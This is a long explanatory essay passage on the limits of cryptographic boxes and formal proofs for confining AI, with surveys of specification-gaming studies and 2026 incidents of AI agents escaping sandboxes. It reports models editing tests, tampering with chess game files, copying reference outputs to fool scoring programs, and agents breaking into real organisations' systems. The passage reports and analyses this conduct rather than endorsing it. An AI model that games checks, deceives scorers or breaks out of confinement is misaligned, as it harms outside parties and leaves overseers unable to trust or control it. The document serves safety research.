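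Christiano later wrote that the cryptography was fine but that he no longer endorsed the idea or found it interesting. In the discussion of *AI Safety Bounty for Practical Homomorphic Encryption*, a commenter who appears to be him explains why. He expects AI systems that companies use widely to cause a lot of trouble well before an AI confined this tightly could do anything transformative. Confining one AI would do little to prevent harm from others that are not confined.

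### A box without a hardness assumption

*A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2026) removes the unproved assumption by splitting the computation among three parties. The method, secure multi-party computation, dates from the 1980s.

Suppose the secret number is 1. Its owner draws a sloping line with height 1 at position 0, such as 1 + 2*x*, and gives Alice, Bob and Charlie its heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 3, 5 and 7. For a second secret, 4, the line 4 + *x* gives them 5, 6 and 7. Each party adds its two numbers to get 8, 11 and 14. These lie on the line 5 + 3*x*, whose height at position 0 is 5, the sum of the secrets.

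For every possible secret, some line passes through a party's point and has that secret as its height at zero. So if the owner chooses the slope at random from a suitable finite set of numbers, a single party learns nothing about the secret, however much computing power it has. Any two parties can recover the secret by pooling their points. Multiplication works on the same principle but requires the parties to exchange messages.

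As with the one-time pad, no restatement or relaxation of a mathematical problem can defeat this box, but substitution still can. The proof assumes that the parties follow the protocol, that nobody overhears their messages, and that no two of them share what they know. Signals leaking from one computer to another would break the last condition even if nobody cheated. The proposal cites confirmed leaks over up to 87.5 metres and recommends placing the computers at least a kilometre apart, though it says this may not be enough.

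The distance between the three parties' computers would slow the box down. In a demonstration, a simple simulation ran only three times slower than normal, but all three parties' data sat on one computer. A message takes at least 3.3 microseconds to travel a kilometre, and in that time a 3-gigahertz processor completes about 10,000 cycles. Sending many messages at once reduces the total delay, except when each step depends on the last.

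The proposal's author had earlier chosen a quantum scheme that was supposed to offer perfect secrecy, but then found a way to extract information about the encrypted program. Even a claim of unconditional security depends on whether its proof is sound.

### Provably safe systems

The physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro want to extend mathematical guarantees to all powerful AI systems and to the machines that such systems could misuse. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), they argue that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. In a talk that year, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark set the goal as harm "being impossible according to the laws of physics".

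Under their plan, people write a specification of what a program must and must not do. An AI writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification. A separate checker verifies the proof, and the hardware runs only programs that have a valid one.

People wouldn't have to trust the AI or understand its proof, because checking a proof is far easier than finding it. One checker is only about 300 lines of code. In a small demonstration, Tegmark and Ziming Liu trained a neural network to add binary numbers, automatically converted what it had learned into ordinary code, and proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including ones not in the training data.

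Tegmark and Omohundro apply the idea to a terrorist group that uses AI to design and release a virus. The design software, the computer chips, the DNA synthesisers and the drones would each not operate without a proof of safety, so the group would have to get past every one of these barriers. Tegmark and Omohundro think engineers can start without defining "harm", using properties that are easier to specify, such as nobody being able to enter a computer without valid credentials.

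In 2023, finding the proofs looked like a major obstacle. The machine-checked proofs AI systems produced in 2026 suggest that Tegmark and Omohundro were right to expect rapid progress. The remaining work is to specify the right property and make sure the physical machine behaves like the one in the proof.

They also argue that safety requires a proof. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that, because computers have finitely many states, a safety property without a proof can be violated, and a powerful AI may find the violation. This holds for a computer that the axioms describe completely. If the description leaves something out, the property may lack a proof only because the description is too weak. If the description is wrong, a valid proof can exist even though the real computer is unsafe.

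### From the model to the machine

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if companies build it with current methods, but they don't ask for proofs of safety. In *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a proof about an AI may not hold for its actual behaviour, because people may be wrong about how the world works.

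Their example is computer memory. An engineer could prove from a circuit diagram that a program can never change a certain memory cell. But in real chips, activity in neighbouring cells can electrically disturb that cell and change its contents, even though the program never writes to it. The proof is correct for the transistors in the diagram, but real transistors behave slightly differently.

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, uses the Perseverance Mars rover to make the same argument. Engineers verified that the lander's software would not fail because of certain internal bugs. They did not prove that the rover would land safely, or even that the computer would keep working if a transistor failed. Dickson cites figures that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. Perfect software would therefore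 reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

Dickson also asks how a buyer would know that the physical machine matches the one described in the proof. A manufacturing defect or a hidden change to one chip would make the proof irrelevant, and finding either might require taking the machine apart.

In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes four levels: the property people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. Each step from one level to the next can introduce an error. Some researchers propose proving an AI safe relative to a mathematical model of the world, but he replies that this still leaves the problem of showing that the model matches the world. He supports formal verification as one method among several.

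Omohundro replied for the proponents of formal verification in the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. His best reply is that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable, which also answers the halting-problem argument.

Omohundro also said that physicists already have a complete formal account of the laws behind everyday phenomena. Another commenter objected that nobody can derive how water freezes from those laws alone, and that engineers rely on measurements and generous safety margins instead. Even if Omohundro is right about the laws, an inspector can't learn from them how a factory made a particular chip or what equipment is next to it.

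Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge much of this in their paper. Their list of unsolved problems includes how to prove that a device will detect every physically possible form of tampering and how to build sensors whose readings a system can trust. So the disagreement is largely about whether anyone can solve these problems in time.

DNA synthesis shows how much a safety proof depends on its specification. Dickson argued that proving a sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. A commenter called this unfair because the proponents had also proposed something narrower, a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. That goal is much more realistic, but a proof about listed pathogens does not cover a harmful sequence missing from the list.

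Software has the same problem. One programmer in the discussion thought it was feasible to prove that a program does what its author wants, even under attack. Proving that the program can't harm anything else is much harder, because it might send a series of innocent-looking requests that trigger an unknown bug in a database somewhere on the internet. The proof would have to cover every such system and every way of harming it.

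Omohundro replied to a similar challenge by saying that he aimed to protect infrastructure from AI attacks. When someone then asked about an AI that builds its own infrastructure in a hidden place, Omohundro called the issue "potentially huge" and said that his long-term designs required all AIs to operate under a single proven infrastructure. That requirement must hold for every AI in the world, and it is political as well as technical.

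### The record of bypassed cryptography

Shamir remarked that attackers usually bypass cryptography, and decades of cases in which the mathematics held mostly fit his remark. The one-time pad is the clearest case because it has a proof of secrecy. In 1943 a researcher at Bell Labs noticed that an oscilloscope elsewhere in the laboratory was picking up signals from a machine that encrypted messages with one-time pads, and the signals revealed the original message. Shannon's theorem covers an eavesdropper who sees only the encrypted text, but this machine also leaked signals.

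The Snowden documents describe bypasses on a much larger scale. According to Gwern's summary, the National Security Agency intercepted computers, tapped cables, altered hardware, obtained keys from the people who held them and exploited software flaws.

Implementation is another common weakness. Anthropic reported in 2026 that the flaws its AI had found in cryptographic libraries, which are ready-made encryption code, were in the implementation, not the underlying mathematics. Schneier on Security's *Implementing Cryptography in AI Systems* describes how researchers broke full AES-128 after building it in the obvious way as a neural network. The network accepted inputs that the definition of AES does not allow, and its outputs revealed the key.

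| Type of failure | Example | What remained true |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment leaks signals | One-time pad machine at Bell Labs | Shannon's proof of secrecy |
| Implementation differs from the definition | AES built as a neural network | The security level of AES-128 |
| Someone alters the hardware | Computers intercepted before delivery | The strength of the ciphers they ran |
| Someone obtains the key | Keys surrendered under legal orders | The difficulty of factoring |
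| An unencrypted copy exists | Private links between data centres | The strength of the encryption used elsewhere |

These are all substitutions, so the claim that the message is safe is false even though the theorem or hardness assumption is still true.

Secrecy probably also biases this record by hiding cases in which agencies broke the mathematics. Gwern's list includes one largely mathematical attack, which used heavy computation against a few numbers that very many systems shared. An AI agent lacks an intelligence agency's legal powers, but it can reach faulty code and unencrypted copies if it has a network connection.

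### What would have to be inside the proof

A security theorem typically has the form

$$\text{for every } A \text{ in } \mathcal{A}, \ \text{Harm}_M(A) \text{ is false}$$

where *M* is a mathematical model of the system, $\mathcal{A}$ is a class of attackers, and $\text{Harm}_M(A)$ means that attacker *A* causes harm in that model. A safety case needs a claim about a particular AI in the actual world. Getting from the theorem to that claim takes three further premises:

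- **The attacker.** The AI, together with anyone who helps it, belongs to $\mathcal{A}$, so it can do nothing that the model doesn't allow.
- **The system.** Everything in the real system that could lead to harm has a counterpart in *M*.
- **The harm.** Whatever people would regard as harm in the real world also counts as harm in *M*.

Mathematics can't prove these premises, because they are claims about the world. The first was false for the neural-network version of AES, since attackers could send inputs that the cipher's definition excludes. The second was false for the Bell Labs machine, and the third may be false for a list of forbidden pathogens.

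A proof that the agent can't learn what the encrypted personnel files contain would need a model that includes AES, the program that implements it, the computer that runs the program, and every copy of the key. The model would also have to include every other copy of the records, such as backups and old emails, and every employee who knows what is in them and might answer a question. If an employee later emailed someone a spreadsheet of the records, the model could become false.

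The company can make the model smaller by giving the agent less access. If the agent runs on an isolated computer with no copy of the records and no way to contact staff, the proof has to cover far fewer routes. But the company wanted the agent to work on its network, and each permission the company restores adds something to the model.

Narrower proofs are still useful. Programmers have proved, with enormous effort, that a small operating-system kernel called seL4 meets its specification. A similar proof for the company's access controls could show that they never let the agent's account open the folder where the key is stored, as long as the hardware works as specified. Testing alone could not rule out that route. AI systems may soon make such proofs much easier to produce. The company would still need other evidence that the key isn't stored anywhere else.

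## Experiments on specification gaming

Experimenters have often given a computer program a task and found that it scored full marks by doing something else. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving its purpose. In many of the experiments, the system can't do the task as intended, or can do so only with difficulty, and the experimenters record what it does instead.

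### A circuit that picked up radio signals

*The Evolved Radio*, by Bird and Layzell, describes how Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steadily repeating signal, from ten transistors. The goal was 25,000 cycles a second. A computer generated candidate circuits, set each one up on a board of programmable switches, measured its output and bred new circuits from the best. Engineers normally time an oscillator with a capacitor, which stores charge, but Layzell left capacitors out.

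Transistors wired together at random almost never oscillate. To get evolution started, Layzell also gave credit for a strong output, even if it was only noise. Above 60 cycles a second, the score was

$$a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\right)$$

where *a* is the strength of the output, *f* is its average frequency, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest of 20 readings taken within two milliseconds, and *k* is a constant. A strong, steady signal close to the target scores well, wherever it comes from.

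Half of the 20 runs produced real oscillators. But some high-scoring circuits did not oscillate stably. They had apparently amplified radio signals from nearby computers, and these signals were steady enough over two milliseconds to score well. Tracks on the circuit board served as the aerial.

Other circuits also depended on the laboratory. Some worked only while the oscilloscope that measured them was connected, and some stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because a simulation contains only the influences its programmer thought to include. Nobody had listed radio waves as an input, and the board had no part meant to receive them. A safety case that lists routes to harm has the same limitation, because it covers only the routes its writers thought to include.

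### Two collections of loopholes

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who evolve programs and virtual creatures. In one, a tool meant to repair a faulty sorting program made it return an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list is never out of order. In another, a candidate program deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring program then gave full marks to every candidate. In a third, a player in a five-in-a-row tournament on an unlimited board won by making extremely distant moves. Its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent the larger board and crashed.

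Closing one loophole sometimes exposed another. Peter Krcah bred virtual creatures to jump and scored them by the height of their centre of gravity. Some evolved into towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far their lowest block rose, and evolution produced creatures shaped like a heavy head on a long pole, which toppled over and swung the foot of the pole into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times better than before.

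Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving faster reproduction, so he tested each mutant separately and removed any that reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing when they received the test's inputs, but reproduced faster and faster outside the test. The test therefore understated what they could do. Anyone who cites an AI's failure on a test in a safety case has to consider that the test may have understated the AI's abilities too.

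These stories can't show how often gaming happens. Lehman and colleagues chose theirs from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits" collection, and the roughly 60 examples Krakovna and colleagues had gathered include only cases where gaming occurred.

Krakovna and colleagues traced many loopholes to assumptions that designers make without noticing. For example, the designers of a traffic-management AI might assume that the routing software has no security flaws. The researchers expected the problem to get worse as algorithms improve, because a stronger algorithm can find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss.

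### Coding tasks with no correct solution

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often language models game tasks that are impossible to do as intended. It used coding tasks with a written description and a set of tests, and altered the tests to contradict the description. In the single-error version, one test expects a wrong answer, such as 5 when the right output is 4. In the contradictory version, one test expects 4 and another expects 5 for the same input.

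No correct program can pass the tests, so these tasks are too hard in the strongest sense. The researchers told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop if they found a faulty test. A model that obeys scores zero, so any model that passes has done something other than the task.

OpenAI's GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the single-error tasks from real software projects and 54% of the contradictory ones. On shorter programming puzzles, it passed only 2.9% of the single-error tasks.

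Some models edited the tests. Others changed how the program compares values, made it answer differently on successive calls, or had it recognise a test and return the expected answer. On the contradictory project tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their passes, while GPT-5 and o3 used a mixture of methods.

Models gamed the impossible version of a task more often when the original was easy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a shortcut takes time to work out in a complicated project. A substitute task can also be hard, and an agent may fail at it.

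Hiding the tests reduced gaming almost to zero, but the models did worse on the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented edits but not other forms of gaming. Letting models stop and ask for human help cut the gaming rate on the contradictory project tasks from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

### A chess engine too strong to beat

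In a 2025 study, Palisade Research, an organisation that studies AI risks, told models to win a chess game against Stockfish, an engine far stronger than they were. The models had access to the files that ran the game, and some changed the position on the board or tried to replace the engine.

*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* gives Palisade's rates as 88% for o3, 36% for a version of OpenAI's o1-preview, and zero for Claude 3.5 and 3.7. It also describes a repeat of the experiment that counted failed attempts as well as successes, in which o3 tried to interfere with the game in 72% of runs, o1-preview in 16%, and three Claude models in none. In one run, o3 described ordinary play in its notes as "unlikely to succeed" before it turned to the program's code.

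A model that changes the position has replaced the task of beating Stockfish with the task of producing a recorded win, without getting better at chess or making the engine weaker.

### When the scoring code is visible

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, calls this sort of behaviour reward hacking. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 gamed 0.7% of its runs on one large collection of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, the rate was about 30%, more than 43 times higher. METR suspects the rate was higher partly because o3 could read the whole scoring program on RE-Bench. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder.

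One RE-Bench task is to speed up a script that fine-tunes (further trains) a language model. The scoring program measures how long the script takes and compares the resulting model with a reference copy. *Quickly Assessing* describes a simplified version of the task, which o3 gamed in 98% of runs. In one of these runs, o3 proposed copying the reference model, which takes seconds and gives a perfect match. The output would be right, but the script would no longer train anything. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results* reports that o3 gamed the original task in all ten runs.

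Misunderstanding doesn't explain all of this. After o3 produced one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered no all ten times. On some other tasks, it reliably answered yes. METR knows of only one case in which a human tester gamed a task like this, even though testers earned more for higher scores. But the testers had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

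### Measurements from 2026

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, tested mostly 2025 models in eight settings, five of which did not involve coding. In one setting, the file that should describe a task is empty, and a model counts as gaming the check if it invents an answer without reporting the problem. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. Every leading model gamed at least some runs in most of the settings. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest average rate, and two Claude models had the lowest.

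The researchers also compared four pairs of openly available models before and after reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. After this training, the models gamed tasks 32% to 170% more often. The average increase was much larger for coding tasks than for the others. Many of the models had trained on coding problems, so they may have learned to game tasks that way.

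*BAITBENCH* (2026) tests seven leading AI agents on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. It classifies 57.1% of their runs as gaming, and the agents often submitted solutions that they had recognised as invalid. The shortcuts were optional, so models sometimes game a task even when it can be done as intended.

Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, collects further results for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. For example, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark in about 80% of its attempts. In June, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol gamed METR's software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. METR therefore did not consider the scores a robust measure of the model's capabilities.

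Also in June, the coding company Cursor had an AI auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 to fix software. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had looked up a known solution instead of working one out.

These rates can't be averaged or read as a trend, because the studies offered different shortcuts and counted different things as gaming. Rogero considers the evidence mixed on whether more capable models game more often. Zhong and colleagues found that they generally did, although newer Claude models gamed less than an older one. On SpecBench, another benchmark, more capable models gamed less.

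The effect of difficulty is also unclear. In ImpossibleBench, easier original tasks led to more gaming. But Rogero reports that Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found that models which didn't game standard tasks sometimes gamed harder variants.

### The effect of telling models not to cheat

Instructions made a large difference in some experiments and almost none in others.

| Experiment | Model | Rate with looser or no instruction | Rate with stricter instruction |
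|---|---|---|---|
| ImpossibleBench, contradictory puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| ImpossibleBench, contradictory puzzles | o3 | more than 85% | 33% |
| ImpossibleBench, contradictory project tasks | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| ImpossibleBench, contradictory project tasks | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Chess, repeat of Palisade's study | o3 | 72% | 12% |
| METR's fine-tuning task | o3 | 80% | 80% |

In one version of its experiment, METR told o3, "Please do not cheat." In other versions, o3 gamed the task in 95% of runs when asked to use only methods that the task's designer probably intended, and in 70% when told that the work would help Alzheimer's research. METR ran each prompt only 20 times, so these differences may be due to chance. In *BAITBENCH*, prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate of gaming by only 6.2 percentage points. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes a test from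 METR's 2026 report in which an Anthropic agent gamed its task even though the programmer had told it not to cheat or use workarounds.

Instructions may work best when they describe the problem and tell the model what to do instead of cheating. The strictest ImpossibleBench prompt told models to stop if a test was faulty and explain why, whereas "do not cheat" gives a model no alternative when the task is impossible. But no experiment has isolated this factor, and the same strict wording had much less effect on the project tasks.

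Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tried forbidding the specific shortcut in each setting. This reduced gaming for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low, and almost eliminated invalid sales. They expect a smaller effect in practice, because developers usually won't know every shortcut they would need to forbid. To forbid them all, a developer would need the same complete list of routes that a safety case needs.

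Even the fall to 1% does little to strengthen an inability argument, because that argument doesn't depend on the system's obedience. Obedience supports a trustworthiness argument, but even a low rate of gaming makes at least one case likely over many runs. If each run has an independent 1% chance of gaming, the chance of at least one case in 300 runs is about 95%.

### Do the prompts invite the behaviour?

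Critics of the chess study object that its prompt encourages interference. It tells the model to win against a powerful engine and to look around, but it doesn't mention a tournament or forbid changing the game files, which are left open. A programmer who edits a game file to see how an engine plays from a losing position isn't cheating, and a model could reasonably take the exercise for a lateral-thinking puzzle. In that case, the result would be better evidence about the effect of the instructions than about the model.

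Defenders reply that chess has well-known rules and that most models given the same prompt played normally. This reply isn't decisive, because some of those models may not have thought of the alternative. The stricter prompts provide better evidence. When told not to cheat, o3 still tried to interfere in 12% of runs and planned or hinted at it in another 24%. ImpossibleBench is also less open to the objection, because its instructions tell models what to do about a faulty test.

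The objection weakens the conclusion that the chess study shows a model is untrustworthy, but it doesn't help an inability argument. An inability argument has to cover users who ask for harm, so evaluators should find out what a model does when invited to break the rules. In the repeat of the chess study, telling models to "win at all costs" raised o1-preview's rate from 16% to 41%. Claude Opus 4 still never interfered, but it planned or hinted at doing so in 27% of runs. Its 0% rate under the ordinary prompt was therefore poor evidence that it couldn't think of another way to win.

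### Weak checks and strict checks

A wrong answer can pass a check only if the check falls short of its purpose. The sorting program was supposed to put a list in order, but the tests checked only that nothing was out of order. A check can also fall short because the system can change it, as when a program deletes the file of correct answers.

A cryptographic check is much stricter. Suppose an attacker already knows the contents of two 16-byte blocks of an AES-encrypted file and tests each guessed key by decrypting them. A wrong key produces the right 256 bits with a probability of about $2^{-256}$. Even if the attacker tried all $2^{128}$ keys, the expected number of false matches would be about $2^{-128}$. This check has no equivalent of the empty list. An AI that tampered with the scoring program in a decryption test could get a recorded pass without learning what was in the file.

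However, a strict check accepts the right answer from any source. A software fix that a model looked up can pass very thorough tests because it works. Similarly, the right key opens the personnel archive whether the agent calculated it or found it in an old email.

The gaming experiments are therefore evidence about substitution, though a few cases are closer to relaxation, such as a program that is correct on every input except the one in the altered test. The experiments provide very little evidence about restatement, because the models avoided the hard problem instead of finding a faster way to solve it. Evidence for restatement has to come from work that passes a strict check, like the attack on HAWK.

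Many of these results show substitution only under easy conditions. The shortcut was often in the same folder as the task, and in some studies the researchers had put it there. Taking a planted shortcut is much easier than finding an unknown route through a network designed to keep the agent out. METR's results are more informative on this point because METR had tried to make its tasks robust to cheating before it tested o3, and o3 still found loopholes METR had missed.

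## Incidents in which AI systems worked around restrictions

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had bypassed restrictions on real computer systems, where nobody had deliberately left a shortcut.

### Claude on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four groups of examples from the company's tests and its staff's use of Claude. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

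Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency and called the real-world impact minimal. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

The data that required a token or a fee most closely resembles the encrypted archive. A safety case that listed the fee as a barrier would have been wrong, even if the fee kept out ordinary visitors. But Anthropic withheld many details to protect the organisations, so outsiders can't tell which restrictions were serious barriers and which did little more than state a rule.

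### Tests that reached other organisations

In an early case from 2024, OpenAI tested o1-preview on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret piece of text, the flag. According to OpenAI's system card for its o1 models, the target had failed to start in one run, so the model couldn't do the exercise as intended. An error in the set-up let the model reach the system that ran the test, and it got the flag from there. OpenAI considered this benign troubleshooting, but also saw elements of power seeking in it, since the model had gathered more resources once its goal proved impossible.

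Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. The prompts said that Claude had no internet access, but Anthropic and its testing partner Irregular had left a connection open by mistake.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with a fictional target in four runs. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. In the third incident, an unreleased research model couldn't reach its fictional target and broke into a real company's application instead. Two of the three organisations told Anthropic they hadn't noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

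OpenAI's case was larger. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. In its technical report, OpenAI says the models had circumvented controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and calls their actions "a byproduct of the models attempting to solve the cybersecurity evaluations".

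Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had started exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

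Many of these agents had tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flags without doing the tasks. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained a flag, so they looked for ways to deceive it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scoring program worked.

The agents had replaced one task with another several times, moving further from the exercise each time. The original tasks were in fact too hard for them. An evaluator who checked only whether the agents had solved those tasks as intended would have recorded a failure and missed that hundreds of agents were inside another company's servers.

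### How often it happens

The rate in Anthropic's runs was six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a rate of about one in five in a separate test by AISI, where Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

Most of the gap probably comes from what each figure counts. Anthropic reviewed runs in which Claude might have got online, whereas AISI deliberately gave the model internet access in its test. The tasks and models also differed. AISI's test had only 43 runs, so the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 36%.

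Anthropic's count was also incomplete, because its first search missed an incident from January. The company found this fourth incident in August while gathering records for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. OpenAI's figures don't give a rate per agent either, because the agents recruited one another and hundreds could use what one agent discovered.

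Nearly all of this evidence comes from the developers. The outside investigators at OpenAI could not examine the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they state that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The investigators had to rely on AI agents to read the records, and Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that one of those agents had taken part in the attack. The investigators don't think it deceived them, but they can't confirm this.

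METR wants future investigators to have much more access. According to The Decoder, METR's requirements include running the models involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour.

The conditions in the cybersecurity tests were also unusual, because the developers had told the models to break into something and had switched off safeguards that their public products have. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Its October report partly supports this, because the cases it describes were much milder, but some of them came from ordinary work inside the company.

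### A faulty set-up or a reckless model

Anthropic at first described the incidents it disclosed in July as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems it attacked were part of a simulation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* similarly attributes the incidents to a configuration error rather than to a model deciding to break out.

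By September, Anthropic regretted having used what Claude wrote to make strong claims about what it believed. Anthropic now saw recklessness and biased reasoning, in which the model favoured any interpretation that let it continue.

The new interpretation came partly from re-running the models from points in the original records with some of the evidence changed. When researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had stopped by itself in the original run but continued in most of the re-runs, so Anthropic may have been lucky that it stopped the first time. Opus 4.7, which had recognised that its target was a real company, attacked much less often when the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

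Training may be part of the cause. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI found its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a direct test of this idea. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating and then put it in simulated incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack other simulated systems, and it did not misbehave to the same degree before this training. Another language model made up the results of its actions, so the test does not show whether a real sandbox would have held it.

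Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, told Axios that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle". She argued that agents will be much more capable in six months and will keep looking for holes if they have the same motives. She wants developers to remove the motive to cheat and to follow shared, enforced rules. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But he also called for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

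The dispute over motives doesn't affect an inability argument, because a barrier that a reckless model can get past won't stop a misled one either.

### What a claim that a sandbox holds rests on

No theorem guarantees that an ordinary sandbox will contain an AI system. The claim that it will depends on the boundary software having no known flaws and being set up correctly.

A sandbox has no security level, the estimate of an attacker's work that a cipher comes with, because nobody knows how many flaws remain in it or how long the next one will take to find. Once someone has found a flaw, using it may take almost no work. Past testing of a sandbox also becomes less reliable evidence over time. AES has not changed since cryptographers began attacking it in 1998, whereas each update to sandbox software can introduce a flaw that earlier testers had no chance to find.

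Most sandboxes also need a few approved openings so that the programs inside can do useful work. OpenAI's test environment gave the agents no direct internet access, but a service they were allowed to use became a route out, as Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. Any program on the other side of an approved opening is part of the boundary too, so any claim that the sandbox is secure has to cover flaws in that program.

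| Case | What was supposed to confine the model | Why it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, 2024 | The test environment | Error in the set-up |
| Anthropic's four incidents | An environment without internet access | Connection left open by mistake |
| OpenAI's agents, July 2026 | An isolated sandbox | Previously unknown flaw |
| AISI's test of Mythos 5 | The intended scope of the exercise | The model went beyond it |

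Only OpenAI's case is much of a test of isolation. In Anthropic's incidents, the models left through an open connection, and AISI's test had no barrier to the internet. Anthropic also searched its recent internal evaluations for escapes. Among those run inside its own sandbox tools, it found none in which a model had broken through the boundary to reach something outside. It did find that models had used several configuration errors, but none of these led to a break-in elsewhere. Good isolation may therefore hold much better than readers of the headlines might think, although in OpenAI's case one new flaw let hundreds of agents out.

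The Next Web reports that an internal OpenAI team saw models reach the open internet from their sandbox in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A claim made in July that the sandbox had no known escapes would have been wrong, and OpenAI already had the evidence.

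Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration. It now asks its partners to check the isolation before every evaluation and to monitor the runs as they happen. Prompts should say "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The second sentence is a claim about the environment, and a model that believes this claim when it is false may treat everything it can reach as part of the exercise.

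Partners should also make sure that each task can be solved, because agents facing an impossible one often look for another way to complete it. The o1-preview run and the Hugging Face attack both began with an impossible task. Nobody has published a comparison with solvable tasks from the same evaluations, so we don't know how much more often agents leave a test when the task is impossible. But the two incidents do suggest that making a task harder is a poor way to keep an agent inside the test.

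### Faster discovery of flaws

The lack of known flaws in a sandbox, as in a cipher, is only as reassuring as the search for them was thorough. A current model may search more thoroughly in a few days than human reviewers do in years.

Models have improved quickly at this kind of work. Anthropic reports that in a simulation of the data breach at the credit agency Equifax, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed all five attempts without specialised hacking tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released a little over a year later, did not need them. The agents that found a new flaw in OpenAI's environment came less than a year after these 2025 results.

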